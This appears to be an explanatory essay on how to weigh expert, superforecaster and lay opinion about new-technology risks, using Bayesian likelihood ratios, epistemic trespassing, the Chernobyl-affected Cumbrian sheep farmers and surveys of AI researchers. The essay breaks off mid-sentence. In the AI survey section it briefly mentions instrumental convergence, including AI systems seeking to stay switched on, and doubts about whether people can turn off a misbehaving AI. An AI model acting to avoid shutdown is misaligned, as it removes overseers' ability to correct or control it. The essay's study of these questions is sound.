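# Weighing Expert and Non-Expert Opinion on the Risks of a New Technology

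## Background: expert opinion as evidence

People learn most of what they know about the danger of an old technology from its failures. Steel bridges, for example, have been in use for more than a century, and engineers can count the collapses. A new technology has hardly any such record, so legislators, insurers and voters who have to make decisions about it rely on other people's opinions. These opinions tend to conflict, with some specialists warning of serious harm while other specialists and many laypeople see little to worry about. The people deciding usually cannot check the technical arguments on either side, so they have to judge how much weight to give each opinion.

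Specialists and generalists can disagree widely about risk. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies methods of prediction, asked specialists and skilled generalist forecasters how likely various global disasters were. The median specialist gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100 and the median generalist 1%, according to the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The two groups then had months to argue and were offered money for persuading others, but few people changed their minds.

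### Who counts as an expert

A *domain expert* is someone with specialist training or working experience in the field that produces the technology. Everyone else is an *outsider*, including specialists in other fields, so an eminent economist is an outsider to reactor design. A *superforecaster* is a generalist with a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments, and is therefore an outsider to most of the fields in question. The usual standard for superforecasters comes from the Good Judgment Project, a university team that took part in tournaments funded by a US intelligence research agency. Between 2011 and 2015, its thousands of volunteers estimated the probabilities of more than 500 world events. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) defines superforecasters as the top 2% of the project's forecasters at the end of each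 year.

Training and experience are indirect signs of expertise, which is harder to observe. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, defines an expert as someone who has a large stock of true beliefs about a field and the skill to reach true answers to new questions in it. Fileva, in *What Do Experts Know?*, also requires deeper understanding and the ability to form justified beliefs without relying entirely on another expert's word. A layperson cannot apply either test, so Fileva recommends looking for institutional marks: the highest level of training, a professional post, and recognition from other experts. A layperson who relies on these marks will occasionally trust a fraud, and will overlook people like the self-taught mathematician Ramanujan before his colleagues recognised him.

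People can define "expert" in a way that gives the answer they want. Lewis and Habryka, who debated deference to experts at a 2018 conference, used the existence of God as their example. Theologians believe in God, philosophers as a whole lean towards atheism, and philosophers of religion, at least in the United States, lean strongly towards theism. The obvious safeguard is to decide who the experts are before looking at what they think. It also helps to check who was counted as an expert in a published figure. The 2022 tournament's "domain experts" were a broader group than the definition above allows. Astral Codex Ten's blog post *The Extinction Tournament* gives climatologists and nuclear policy experts as examples, and people in those jobs often study a danger without working on the technology behind it.

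### How an opinion becomes evidence

A person's opinion that a reactor is dangerous is evidence of danger only if the person would have been less likely to hold it had the reactor been safe. Goldman gives the example of someone resting in a parked car with closed eyes who hears a voice nearby describing the make and colour of each passing car. The listener has some reason to believe the descriptions, but loses it on seeing that the speaker is wearing a blindfold, because what the speaker says does not depend on which cars are passing.

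Bayes' rule turns this idea into arithmetic. It starts from a *prior*, the probability that a person gives to a claim before counting the evidence in question. The rule is easiest to use with *odds*, the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A racehorse with odds of 7 to 5 has a 7/12 chance of winning, to borrow an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003). The evidence enters as a *likelihood ratio*. For a warning about a technology, this is how probable the warning is if the technology is dangerous, divided by how probable it is if the technology is safe. Then:

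odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio

Suppose a buyer is looking at an old house and, to use made-up figures, one in ten houses of that type has failing foundations. The prior is 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. A surveyor inspects the house and warns that the foundations are failing. This surveyor gives that warning for 80% of houses with failing foundations and 20% of houses with sound ones, so the likelihood ratio is 80/20, or 4. The warning raises the odds to 4 to 9, a probability of about 31%. The buyer should take the warning seriously but still think the foundations are more likely sound than not. An all-clear from the same surveyor would have had a likelihood ratio of 20/80, lowering the odds to 1 to 36 and the probability to a little under 3%.

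The surveyor's confidence and reputation matter only if they go with a better ability to tell bad houses from good ones. A surveyor who warned buyers about every house would have a ratio of 1 and would leave the buyer's estimate at 10%.

The prior also matters. A neighbour who began at 1% would end at about 4% after the same warning. People with different priors can still agree on the likelihood ratio for surveyors' warnings, because someone can go back through old reports and count which houses later cracked. Nobody can do that for a technology that is not yet widely used, so the likelihood ratio is itself a judgment, and much of the dispute about expert opinion is about the size of that ratio.

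Mizrahi, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, argues that nobody has justified treating expert judgment as evidence. Experiments on forecasting and diagnosis often find that experts do no better than novices, and experts share many of the novices' biases. For example, irrelevant starting figures sway judges, and physicians choose differently when the same treatment is described as a loss rather than a gain. Experienced programmers, like beginners, favour tests that fit what they already believe about their software. Mizrahi compares relying on expert judgment to trusting a watch that is right 55% of the time, which nobody would do.

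A source that is right 55% of the time on yes-or-no questions, whichever answer is true, still provides weak evidence. Its likelihood ratio is 55/45, or about 1.2, which would move the house buyer's estimate from 10% to 12%. People who share a bias can also differ in knowledge. A physician and a patient can both be misled by how a treatment is framed, even though the physician knows far more about the disease. Mizrahi's evidence does count against large likelihood ratios for expert opinion, especially on forecasts, where experts seldom get the quick correction that a surveyor gets from a cracked wall.

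### The novice and the two experts

Unlike the house buyer, who had only one opinion to deal with, Goldman's novice hears two experts contradict each other and has to decide which to believe, or at least which to believe more. Scientists have an easier time judging one another because they can test a colleague against what they already know about the field. The novice has no opinions in the field reliable enough for this, and so needs evidence about the experts themselves. Goldman lists five sources of such evidence.

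A novice can judge rival experts partly by their arguments. Many of the premises are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that a novice can't tell whether they are true. But a novice can still see whether one expert answers every objection while the other leaves some standing, in which case the first probably knows more. Goldman adds that quickness and polish are poor signs of knowledge. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, is harsher and expects a well-prepared debater to outshine a genuine expert every time, unless the expert is also a skilled debater. A new technology also has few past failures for either side to cite, and failures are evidence a novice can understand.

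How much weight agreement among experts adds depends on how they came to agree. If a second surveyor, as good as the first, inspects the house independently and gives the same warning, the two ratios multiply to 16 and the probability of bad foundations rises to 64%. If the second surveyor signs whatever the first one wrote, the probability stays at 31%. Goldman proves that a second expert's agreement adds support only if that expert is more likely to agree when the first is right than when the first is wrong. A colleague who endorses 80% of the first surveyor's warnings, whether correct or mistaken, therefore adds nothing. One who endorses 90% of the correct warnings and 60% of the mistaken ones adds a further ratio of 1.5, which raises the probability from 31% to 40%.

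Levy doubts that a novice can ever make this distinction, because scientists routinely and properly rely on one another, and the right amount of reliance varies by field. The distinction is probably even harder to make in a young field, where many specialists may have learned from the same few people and there are no accidents for them to investigate separately.

Goldman treats credentials as a further kind of agreement, because examiners pass candidates who have mastered the methods, and accept the basic facts, that the examiners themselves regard as fundamental. In long-running disputes, both sides tend to have credentials. Levy mentions Frederick Seitz, a president of the US National Academy of Sciences who became an ally of the organised doubters of climate science. New technologies raise a more basic problem because they do not yet have a settled profession of risk assessors. A degree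 or a senior post may show that someone can build the technology, which is a different skill from estimating the harm it could do.

An expert's interests are often the easiest evidence for a novice to get. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. A bias shared by a whole field is harder to see, because the colleagues a novice might ask for a second opinion have it too. The people who know a new technology best also often earn their living from it, so a novice who ignores everyone with a stake may have hardly any informed people left to consult.

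The remaining source of evidence is an expert's track record, which Goldman thinks may be the best. Sometimes only an expert can make a prediction, but anyone can check it later. In 2001 few people could have said whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to tell. If an expert is right about many such things, a novice can recognise the expert's skill without sharing it. Levy replies that the successes themselves are often disputed. New brake pads that work well show that the mechanic can fit them, but not whether the car needed them.

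The larger obstacle for a new technology is slow feedback. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) note in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that the questions that matter most for policy may take decades to settle. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that only 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament had known answers when the organisers scored the first batch. Accuracy on those 38 had almost no correlation with views about long-run risk. Even humanity's survival to 2100 would be weak evidence about whether specialists or superforecasters were right. Their median estimates of the probability of survival were 94% and 99% respectively, so survival would favour the superforecasters' estimate by a likelihood ratio of only about 1.05.

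Levy concludes that the five criteria can extend trust a person already has but cannot create it. People who reject climate science also check credentials, and they accept those from institutions they trust. This is a serious objection to the idea that someone with no existing trust could pick the right expert, but a weaker one to the more modest aim of adjusting a probability. A buyer who knows only that the surveyor's ratio is between 3 and 5 can still raise their estimate from 10% to between 25% and 36% after a warning. The warning is worthless if the buyer has to put the ratio at 1, and people who distrust experts on a new technology often treat every warning as if its ratio were 1.

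Dismissing expert warnings about a new technology raises the *symmetry problem*. A reason for ignoring a source's warnings also removes, or at least changes, the weight of its reassurances. Someone who dismisses every expert warning therefore has to stop relying on expert reassurance as well, and may then have no testimony left that could change their mind.

An assessment that allows for this goes through the following steps in order:

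1. Divide the risk question into parts, and decide which group can answer each part.
2. Write down every reason for discounting a source, and apply it to the source's reassurance as well as its alarm.
3. Correct for who enters the field and who answers surveys.
4. Correct for financial and other interests.
5. Make sure that the source's disagreement is not itself the ground for distrusting it.
6. Look up the forecasting records of specialists, superforecasters and the public, as far as they go.
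7. Try the method on older warnings that events have since confirmed or refuted, starting with nuclear weapons.
8. Combine the opinions into one estimate, counting overlapping opinions only for what each one adds.

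## Which part of a risk question each group can answer

Whether a technology is dangerous involves several questions, and few people know enough to answer all of them. During the Covid-19 pandemic, governments imposed lockdowns on the advice of epidemiologists. Fileva points out that lockdowns have many effects outside epidemiologists' expertise, including economic costs and perhaps depression caused by isolation in some people who live alone. Epidemiologists could say how much a lockdown would slow infections, but judging whether it was a good idea overall also required the knowledge of economists and psychiatrists.

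The danger of a new technology can be divided into six parts: whether anyone can build it, how soon, how it could fail, who would be at risk, how institutions would respond, and how bad the result would be. Suppose a company plans to build a nuclear reactor of a new design near hills where farmers keep sheep.

| Part of the question | For the reactor | Whose knowledge bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Can anyone build it? | Will the design produce power as planned? | Reactor physicists and engineers |
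| How soon? | When will the first one start up? | Engineers on the technical work; financiers, licensing officials and superforecasters on delays |
| How does it fail? | Which faults could release radioactive material, and how often? | Reactor safety engineers; operators of similar plants |
| Who is at risk? | Where would the material go, and who would breathe or eat it? | Meteorologists, soil scientists, ecologists, and farmers who know where their animals graze |
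| How will institutions respond? | Would officials find the contamination, admit it and keep bad food out of the shops? | Historians of earlier accidents; people who have dealt with those officials; superforecasters |
| How bad is the result? | How many people would fall ill, and what else would people lose? | Radiation epidemiologists on illness; economists on costs; residents on what they value |

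The domain experts here are reactor physicists and engineers, whose training mainly helps them judge whether the design works and how it fails. Most people who know about fallout, food inspection or hill farming are outsiders to reactor design. The last question is also partly about values. An epidemiologist can estimate the number of extra cancers, but has no special authority on whether losing a farming community would be worse than paying more for electricity.

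Once each group has answered its own part, the answers can be combined. Each one takes the earlier ones for granted, so the probabilities multiply. To use made-up figures, suppose that there is a 60% chance that the company finishes the reactor, and that engineers give a finished reactor a 1% chance of a serious release during its working life. Meteorologists and soil scientists think that half of such releases would contaminate grazing land. People who know the food inspectors give a 20% chance that contaminated meat would reach the shops anyway. The probability of contaminated meat in the shops is then:

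0.6 × 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.0006, or about 1 in 1,700

An engineer who gives a single figure for the whole risk has to guess the parts that other people know about. If they assume that food inspectors fail only 2% of the time, they will put the risk at 1 in 17,000, which is ten times too low, even if they are entirely right about the reactor. Someone who hears only the final figure can't see where the mistake is.

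Splitting a question can also introduce errors. If each of the four estimates is a third too low, the product is only about a fifth of what it should be. The calculation covers only one route to harm. Contaminated milk and drinking water need separate calculations, and an assessor who forgets one of them will understate the total. Asking a few people to estimate the whole risk directly is therefore a useful check. A large gap between their estimates and the calculated total suggests that someone has left out a route or misjudged a part.

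### Having more evidence and judging it better

People who know about the same part of a question can deserve trust for different reasons. The philosopher Ned Hall distinguishes two kinds of expert in *Two mistakes about credence and chance* (2004). A *database-expert* has information that the listener lacks. An *analyst-expert* may know no more than the listener, but is better at working out what the information supports. Hall was writing about how far objective chance should guide a person's beliefs, but the distinction applies to human experts too.

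The two kinds call for different rules of deference. Suppose the listener trusts the expert completely and wants to know the probability of some claim A. With a database-expert, who already has all the listener's evidence and more, the listener can simply adopt the expert's figure:

P(A, given that the expert's probability is x) = x

An analyst-expert may be missing something that the listener knows. The listener should therefore adopt the probability that the expert would give after taking account of the listener's own evidence, E:

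P(A, given E and that the expert's probability of A given E is x) = x

Suppose a superforecaster reads everything public about the new reactor and gives a 1% chance of a serious release. A former employee of the company hears the forecast and knows that an important valve keeps jamming in tests. The former employee shouldn't adopt the 1%, because the superforecaster didn't know about the valve, but should mention it and ask again. If the superforecaster thinks jamming is three times as likely in a design that will have a release as in one that won't, the odds rise from 1:99 to 3:99, and the probability rises to about 3%.

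Specialists in a new technology are often database-experts. They have seen unpublished tests and talked to the people who ran them, and they know which published results their colleagues doubt. Superforecasters, as skilled generalists, are closer to analyst-experts. This suggests asking specialists how the technology fails and giving superforecasters more say on delays and official responses, where much of the evidence is public and earlier cases are a useful guide.

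Johnston makes a related point about intelligence analysts in *Reducing Analytic Error*. Experts beat novices at recognising patterns and solving problems, but Johnston thinks their narrow expertise makes their forecasts unreliable. To remedy this, Johnston proposes adding specialists in method to teams of subject experts.

Hall's distinction also helps to explain disagreements. If a specialist and a superforecaster disagree because the specialist knows more facts, their views should move closer together once the specialist shares those facts. Participants in the 2022 tournament argued for months and few changed their minds, so missing facts probably don't explain the whole gap. The rest may come from how people judge the facts. Superforecasters aren't necessarily better at this, because a person may need years of training to see which detail in an engineering report matters.

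### Experts who leave their field

The chemist Linus Pauling won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and for campaigning against nuclear weapons. He later announced that very large doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and cure the common cold. Medical researchers tested the treatment and found that it had neither effect, and Pauling accused them of fraud and careless work. *Epistemic Trespassing* (Ballantyne, 2019) includes this case among its opening examples of experts who pass judgment in fields where they lack expertise. Admiral William Leahy, who knew conventional explosives, made a comparable mistake when he predicted that the atomic bomb would not go off.

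Ballantyne holds that an expert in a field needs enough of the relevant evidence and enough skill to interpret it. Someone who lacks either one can trespass by judging questions in that field. A superforecaster who has not read the technical literature lacks evidence, while an engineer who has read many economics papers may lack the skill to judge them.

Trespassing is easy to spot when a chemist prescribes vitamins, but harder to spot on what Ballantyne calls *hybridized* questions, which need evidence or skills from more than one field. One example is what caused the extinction that ended the Cretaceous period, since palaeontologists, geologists, climatologists and oceanographers all have something to contribute. Another is how dangerous a reactor is. An engineer who states the total risk to the public has therefore probably trespassed, even while talking only about reactors, whether the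 engineer says the public is safe or in danger.

Ballantyne considers three defences a trespasser might offer. One is that the other field has nothing relevant to add. This is sometimes true, as when astronomers ignore astrology, but a person who knows little about a field is badly placed to dismiss it. Another is that evidence from the trespasser's own field settles the matter. If it did, it would be hard to explain why well-informed people still disagree.

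The remaining defence is that skills carry over from one field to another. Ballantyne describes a 1941 experiment in which boys at a Cincinnati school fired BB guns at an underwater target. Some had first learned how water bends light, and when the experimenters changed the target's depth, these boys needed fewer shots to hit it than the others did. Knowledge can therefore transfer, at least when the same principle governs both tasks. Ballantyne reads the wider research as showing that transfer between fields is difficult, and that people who fail at it often believe they have succeeded. Someone whose skills do transfer still lacks the other field's evidence.

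Superforecasters depend on this defence more than anyone, because they forecast on subjects they have not studied. They also have better grounds for it than most people, since their scores cover many subjects. But those scores come mainly from short-run questions, so they are weaker evidence about whether forecasting skill transfers to slower dangers.

A specialist who wants to avoid trespassing can learn the other field or answer a narrower question. Ballantyne also allows conditional claims, in which the specialist says what would follow if another field established some fact. For example, an engineer can say how much caesium would escape if a certain valve failed during a fire, and let someone else estimate the chance of a fire. An assessor needs such claims for calculations like the one for contaminated meat.

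Non-specialists can sometimes detect epistemic trespassing, where experts make claims outside their field, without understanding the technical argument. *Epistemic Trespassing and Expert Witness Testimony* (2022) argues that judges and jurors can often recognise it by examining a witness's credentials and track record. It also argues that witnesses who trespass don't fix the problem just by saying that they are not speaking as experts. A court may need that strict rule, but someone gathering estimates can be more lenient, because they can easily count a guess as an outsider's if the person giving it says so.

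*Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, a blog post, raises a good objection to all this by asking who gets to define the boundaries of expertise. The people who build a new technology could claim every question about its safety as their field and then dismiss all critics as trespassers. Splitting the question makes that harder. If the builders claim to know how food inspectors will behave, an assessor can ask whether they have worked with any recently. Ballantyne also defines a field by a set of questions rather than by the profession that claims it. The boundaries remain blurred, and people will disagree about what evidence a question needs, so a charge of trespassing is better treated as a reason to have less confidence in someone's opinion than as a reason to ignore it.

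### Why the public and experts rank dangers differently

Laypeople often fear technologies that specialists consider safe. The psychologist Paul Slovic, whose *Perception of Risk* (1987) is the best-known account of this difference, had people rate hazards on many qualities and found that the qualities fell into two main groups. The first, *dread*, covers how uncontrollable, catastrophic, fatal or unfairly distributed a hazard seems. The second, unfamiliarity, covers how new, invisible, slow to take effect or poorly understood by science it is. Laypeople judged a hazard riskier the more they dreaded it, while experts' ratings followed expected annual deaths much more closely. Forty members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, ranked nuclear power the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while 15 risk experts ranked it 20th.

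Experts and laypeople may partly have been answering different questions. Average deaths per year leave out how bad the worst year could be and whether the people at risk agreed to the risk. Laypeople can care about those things without misjudging the number of deaths. A new technology may have no useful average, and the size of the worst outcome is a large part of what an assessor wants to know. However, dread is a poorer guide to how often something fails. For example, people may fear a reactor more because they can't see radiation, but that doesn't make a leak more likely.

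The evidence that experts judge risk differently from the public is weaker than its reputation suggests. Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Differences in expert and lay judgements of risk*, reviewed the nine studies that had compared the two groups and found little evidence that experts' judgements were different or more accurate. The early studies had weak methods, and in the later ones social and demographic differences between the groups could explain the results. For example, if most of the experts in a study are well-paid men and most of the laypeople are not, a difference in their answers may have little to do with expertise.

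Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2002) report in *An empirical test of the relative validity of expert and lay judgments* that only one earlier study had checked expert and lay judgments of risk against real death rates. The experts in that study were more accurate than the laypeople, but there were only 15 of them, from a mixture of backgrounds. Wright and colleagues compared insurance underwriters with university students and found that both groups were quite good at ranking lethal events by likelihood. They question the assumption that professional risk assessors are better at judging the size of a risk.

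This is a reason to doubt that experts are generally better at judging danger, but it is weaker evidence about new technologies. Students have heard about common causes of death all their lives, but most have never heard anything about how a new reactor could fail. A specialist has much more information about that, even if specialists are no better at judging danger.

Specialists sometimes worry more than the public. In *Scientists worry about some risks more than the public*, Scheufele, Corley and colleagues (2007) asked the same questions of 1,015 American adults by telephone and 363 scientists and engineers by post. The 363 worked in nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of molecules. They came from a list of about 1,000 first or contact authors in the United States whose work in the field other researchers had cited at least five times. About 40% of the scientists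 and 31% of the public responded.

The scientists were more concerned than the public about two of the seven risks in the survey. Occupational Health & Safety's *Nanotechnology Survey* (2007) reports that 20% of the scientists and 15% of the public thought new forms of pollution might emerge, and that more than 30% of the scientists and 20% of the public were concerned about human health. The public worried more about the other five: loss of privacy, terrorism, an arms race, unemployment and self-replicating robots.

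This pattern makes sense once the question is split by type of risk. These scientists study subjects close to how small particles behave in lungs and rivers, and to whether anyone could build a robot that copies itself. Their relative alarm about the particles and relative calm about the robots therefore both deserve extra weight. Their training is less relevant to jobs, privacy or terrorism, so there is less reason to prefer their opinion on those risks to anyone else's.

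Scheufele and colleagues suggest another reason for the scientists' concern. Researchers and officials had been discussing the lack of safety research for some time, and campaigners had been lobbying regulators, while most of the public had heard little about either. The scientists may have been repeating a worry common in their profession as well as reporting what they had seen in the laboratory. The survey can't separate the two, but it does show that working on a technology doesn't always make people less worried about it than the public. A smaller Swiss survey, of 375 laypeople and 46 experts, had found the more usual pattern for the same technology, with experts less worried than laypeople.

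On AI, experts and the public gave similar risk estimates, while superforecasters gave much lower ones. *Artificial General Intelligence, Existential Risk, and Human Risk Perception* (Mandel, 2023) compares estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100, collected by the organisers of the 2022 tournament. The median was 3% among 32 AI experts, 2% among 912 college graduates and 0.38% among 89 superforecasters. Mandel says it is unclear why experts and non-experts agreed. The graduates may have been repeating what they had heard from experts, in which case their estimate adds little to the experts' own.

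### The sheep farmers of Cumbria

Hill farmers in Cumbria, in north-west England, knew things that government scientists needed to know after the Chernobyl accident of 1986. In early May, thunderstorms washed radioactive caesium from the Soviet reactor onto the British hills. Scientists and ministers said at first the effects would be negligible. On 20 June the government banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in the affected areas. It said the ban would last three weeks, but the last restrictions ended 26 years later, in June 2012. *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK* (Nisbet, 2026) puts the number of farms affected across the country at about 9,000, with more than 4 million sheep.

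The three-week forecast was based on the fact that lambs excrete caesium quickly, with the concentration in their bodies halving about every 12 days. Officials had found 1,500 becquerels (radioactive decays per second) per kilogram in samples from the Cumbrian hills, above the legal limit of 1,000. A lamb that started at 1,500 and took in no more caesium would fall below the limit in about a week and reach roughly 450 after three weeks.

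But the lambs kept taking in caesium. The scientists had expected the soil to bind it, because research on lowland clay had found that it did. Upland soils are acid and peaty, and caesium stays mobile in them. Plants took it up through their roots, sheep ate the plants, and the contamination continued year after year.

The sociologist Brian Wynne interviewed farmers in the area at length, and describes in *Misunderstood misunderstanding* what they had noticed. Scientists spread the mineral bentonite on the ground to see whether it would absorb the caesium, and fenced sheep into small plots to compare different amounts. The farmers said that hill sheep are used to roaming open land and would lose condition behind a fence, which would ruin the experiment. The scientists went ahead, and later abandoned the experiment for that reason. Officials also advised farmers to keep their lambs on the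 cleaner valley grass for longer. Every farmer knew that there was very little valley grass, and one told the interviewers that it would be "reduced to a desert in days".

This knowledge concerned who and what was at risk, and whether the official response would work. The farmers had acquired it by keeping sheep on those hills, and expertise in reactor physics could not have replaced it. However, they did not know the chemistry of caesium in peat. Some ecologists told Wynne that they had known about it and had warned the government at the time, but that advisers with a background in physical science had ignored them. If so, specialists in a neighbouring field had the knowledge needed to avoid the most expensive mistake.

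Many farmers also suspected that the caesium came from Sellafield, a nuclear plant on the nearby coast where a reactor had caught fire in 1957. The authorities had kept much about that fire secret. Government scientists replied that they could identify the source from the ratio of two forms of caesium, one of which decays much faster than the other. The ratio was about two to one in fresh material from Chernobyl and about ten to one in older material from Sellafield. They said confidently that the contamination came from Chernobyl, but later admitted that only about half of it did. The rest came from sources including the 1957 fire and nuclear weapons tests.

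The farmers were therefore partly right. Some of their arguments were poor, such as the claim that the hot spots were where steam from the cooling towers touched the hills, although scientists do accept that low cloud can deposit radioactive material. Their better argument was about the institutions, because they had lived beside Sellafield for decades and had seen officials make confident statements and then withdraw them. They could not measure caesium ratios, but they had good reason to give official reassurance a likelihood ratio closer to 1 than the officials expected.

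Other parts of the question needed the scientists. Farmers later helped monitoring teams take measurements, but radiation specialists had to work out what those measurements meant for people who ate the meat. Nisbet reports that, based on surveys in 2010 and 2011, the people who ate the most received an estimated dose of no more than 0.21 millisieverts a year, below the reference level of 1. That calculation finally allowed the government to lift the restrictions.

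Nisbet's account of how officials treated the farmers agrees with Wynne's but relies heavily on it, so it adds little independent support. Generalising from one case is also risky. Times Higher Education's *Woolly thinking in the field* reviews a book of local studies that seems to have taken Wynne's as its model. According to the review, the residents in the book had great difficulty understanding the science, rarely knew where to find reliable information and were generally suspicious of experts. The Cumbrian farmers' daily experience with the animals and land was more useful than suspicion. Before giving extra weight to a local opinion, an assessor should ask what the person does that could have taught them the answer.

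### What AI specialists know about AI safety

Specialists can also know different parts of their own subject. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning, the methods behind modern AI. Most were academic researchers, and about 9% worked on AI safety. The survey asked how well they knew four concepts from machine learning and four from AI safety, and how much they agreed with claims about risk.

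Many respondents did not know the safety concepts. One was *instrumental convergence*, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on. Only 21% knew it at least fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name. People who knew it better were less likely to agree that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated. The correlation was −0.23, so differences in familiarity account for about 5% of the variation in that opinion. The contrast was larger for *scalable oversight*, the study of how to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors. Among those familiar with it, 15% agreed that people can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest.

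Field suggests that some scepticism about AI risk comes from not having read the research. On this view, the least concerned specialists are unknowingly speaking outside their expertise. They assume that knowing how to build AI systems also qualifies them to say how the systems could fail. Field quotes the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who points out that software developers are likewise not necessarily experts in cybersecurity. If this is right, an assessor should give less weight to specialists who dismiss the danger without knowing the arguments for it.

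The same correlation would appear if concern came before knowledge. People who already worry about AI have a reason to read about AI safety, and those who find the risk far-fetched have little reason to learn the field's vocabulary. If concern does come first, knowing the term "instrumental convergence" is partly a sign of which community someone belongs to, and counting only the opinions of people who know it would over-represent those who were already worried.

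Some details of the survey make the second reading hard to rule out. Most of the safety researchers came from a fellowship programme in Cambridge that also supported Field's study. There were about ten of them at most, but their average agreement that the risks are overstated was 1.57 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. Because they also knew much more about the safety concepts, even such a small group could produce a good part of the correlation of −0.23. Recalculating it without them would help check this. Only about 10% of the people Field emailed replied, and Field acknowledges that those already interested in safety may have been more likely to reply.

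Field also ran an experiment in which respondents read one of four short passages, chosen at random. Three were warnings about technology, and the fourth was a magazine article about AI that did not mention extinction. If ignorance of the arguments were the main reason for scepticism, the warnings should have made people noticeably more concerned than the article did. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but too little for Field to conclude that the passages had an effect. This is only weak evidence against the first reading, because respondents spent less than five minutes on the passages and only 87 people reached the last part of the survey.

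The most concerned respondents knew slightly less about machine learning than the others. Splitting the question is more useful than using the survey to dismiss either the worried or the sceptical. Safety researchers were more inclined than academics to think that existing methods could produce AI better at science than the best human scientists (average scores of 3.57 and 2.40), and much less inclined to think that people can always turn a misbehaving system off (1.29 and 2.93). Training in machine learning is more relevant to the first disagreement, and study of how systems could escape control is more relevant to the second. An assessor who asks about the two separately, instead of asking for a single figure for the danger of AI, can give different people the most weight on each.

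## The symmetry problem in discounting experts

When specialists warn about their own technology, people often call them biased, because they may want attention or exaggerate the importance of their work. People also often dismiss warnings from outsiders as ignorant, because outsiders have never built the technology. Either complaint may be fair in a particular case. But everyone is either a specialist or an outsider, so a listener who always accepts both complaints will dismiss every warning, even if the right person is found to answer each part of a risk question.

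This listener can't keep the reassurances either. The argument goes as follows:

1. As with the house surveyor, a warning is evidence only if it is more likely when the danger is real.
2. Dismissing specialists' warnings entirely as bias means assuming that specialists would warn just as often about a safe technology as about a dangerous one.
3. Dismissing outsiders' warnings entirely as ignorance means assuming the same about outsiders.
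4. A group that warns equally often in both cases also reassures equally often in both cases, so its reassurance isn't evidence of safety.
5. No testimony can then move the listener's estimate in either direction, and the listener is left with the prior.

None of these steps depends on experts being reliable or the technology being dangerous. A listener who began at 1% can stay there, but can't cite calm specialists as a reason. The argument also applies to a pessimist who thinks insiders reassure the public to protect their profits and outsiders do so because they don't understand the danger. If the pessimist gives no weight to any reassurance, they can't count warnings as evidence either.

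### How much a warning and a reassurance are worth

The fourth step follows from the definition of the likelihood ratio. Let *a* be the probability that a group of experts voices concern if the technology is dangerous, and *b* the probability that it voices concern if the technology is safe. Suppose for now that the group always either voices concern or reassures. It then reassures with probability 1 − *a* if the technology is dangerous and 1 − *b* if it is safe, so:

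likelihood ratio of concern = *a* / *b*

likelihood ratio of reassurance = (1 − *a*) / (1 − *b*)

If *a* and *b* are equal, both ratios are 1 and neither report changes the probability of danger. If *a* is larger than *b*, the first ratio is above 1 and the second is below 1, because 1 − *a* is smaller than 1 − *b*. A group's concern therefore can't be worthless while its reassurance is informative, and if its concern raises the probability of danger, its reassurance must lower it.

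The two reports can still differ greatly in strength. The made-up figures below describe one group prone to alarm, such as campaigners who object to most new technologies, and one prone to reassurance, such as the engineers who designed the technology. The listener starts at 10% in both cases.

| | Alarm-prone group | Reassurance-prone group |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of concern if dangerous (*a*) | 95% | 30% |
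| Chance of concern if safe (*b*) | 80% | 3% |
| Likelihood ratio of concern | 1.19 | 10 |
| Likelihood ratio of reassurance | 0.25 | 0.72 |
| Estimate after concern | 12% | 53% |
| Estimate after reassurance | 3% | 7% |

A listener who says of the campaigners "they always say that" is nearly right, since their warning adds only about two percentage points. But if the campaigners judged a technology safe, the listener should cut the estimate by more than two-thirds. Their all-clear has the same ratio as the surveyor's in the earlier house example, even though the surveyor's warnings were much stronger evidence than theirs. The engineers' reassurance is expected, so it changes the estimate little, but a warning from them should make the listener think danger slightly more likely than not.

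Bias and ignorance therefore call for different discounts. Ignorance brings *a* and *b* closer together, which weakens a group's reports in both directions. Bias raises both or lowers both, which weakens the reports the group is inclined to make but can leave the opposite reports strong. If specialists are biased towards alarm, that is a reason to listen carefully when they are calm.

A listener can therefore legitimately discount warnings and reassurances by very different amounts. If *a* is 95% and *b* is 94%, a warning raises the listener's estimate of the risk from 10% to only 10.1%, while a reassurance lowers it to 8.5%. Nobody can measure *a* and *b* for a technology with no record, so a listener can choose figures that come close to a one-sided discount. But a group that fit such figures would rarely reassure anyone (only about 6% of the time in this example), so a listener who relies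 on its frequent reassurances must have the figures wrong.

If experts can also stay silent, a listener can consistently dismiss their warnings and accept their reassurances, but must then treat their silence as evidence of danger. Suppose that a group voices concern half the time whether or not the technology is dangerous. It reassures people 10% of the time if the technology is dangerous and 30% of the time if it is safe, and otherwise says nothing. Its concern then has a ratio of 1 and its reassurance a ratio of one-third, which is the one-sided discount that the two-report case ruled out. But the group is silent 40% of the time if the technology is dangerous and 20% of the time if it is safe, so its silence has a ratio of 2 and raises a 10% estimate of danger to 18%.

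### Conservation of expected evidence

The same result holds for any kind of evidence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, calls the general rule *conservation of expected evidence* in an essay of that name, *Conservation of Expected Evidence*. Before hearing a report, a listener can work out where each possible report would leave the estimate and how probable each report is. The average of those later estimates, weighted by probability, must equal the estimate that the listener has now:

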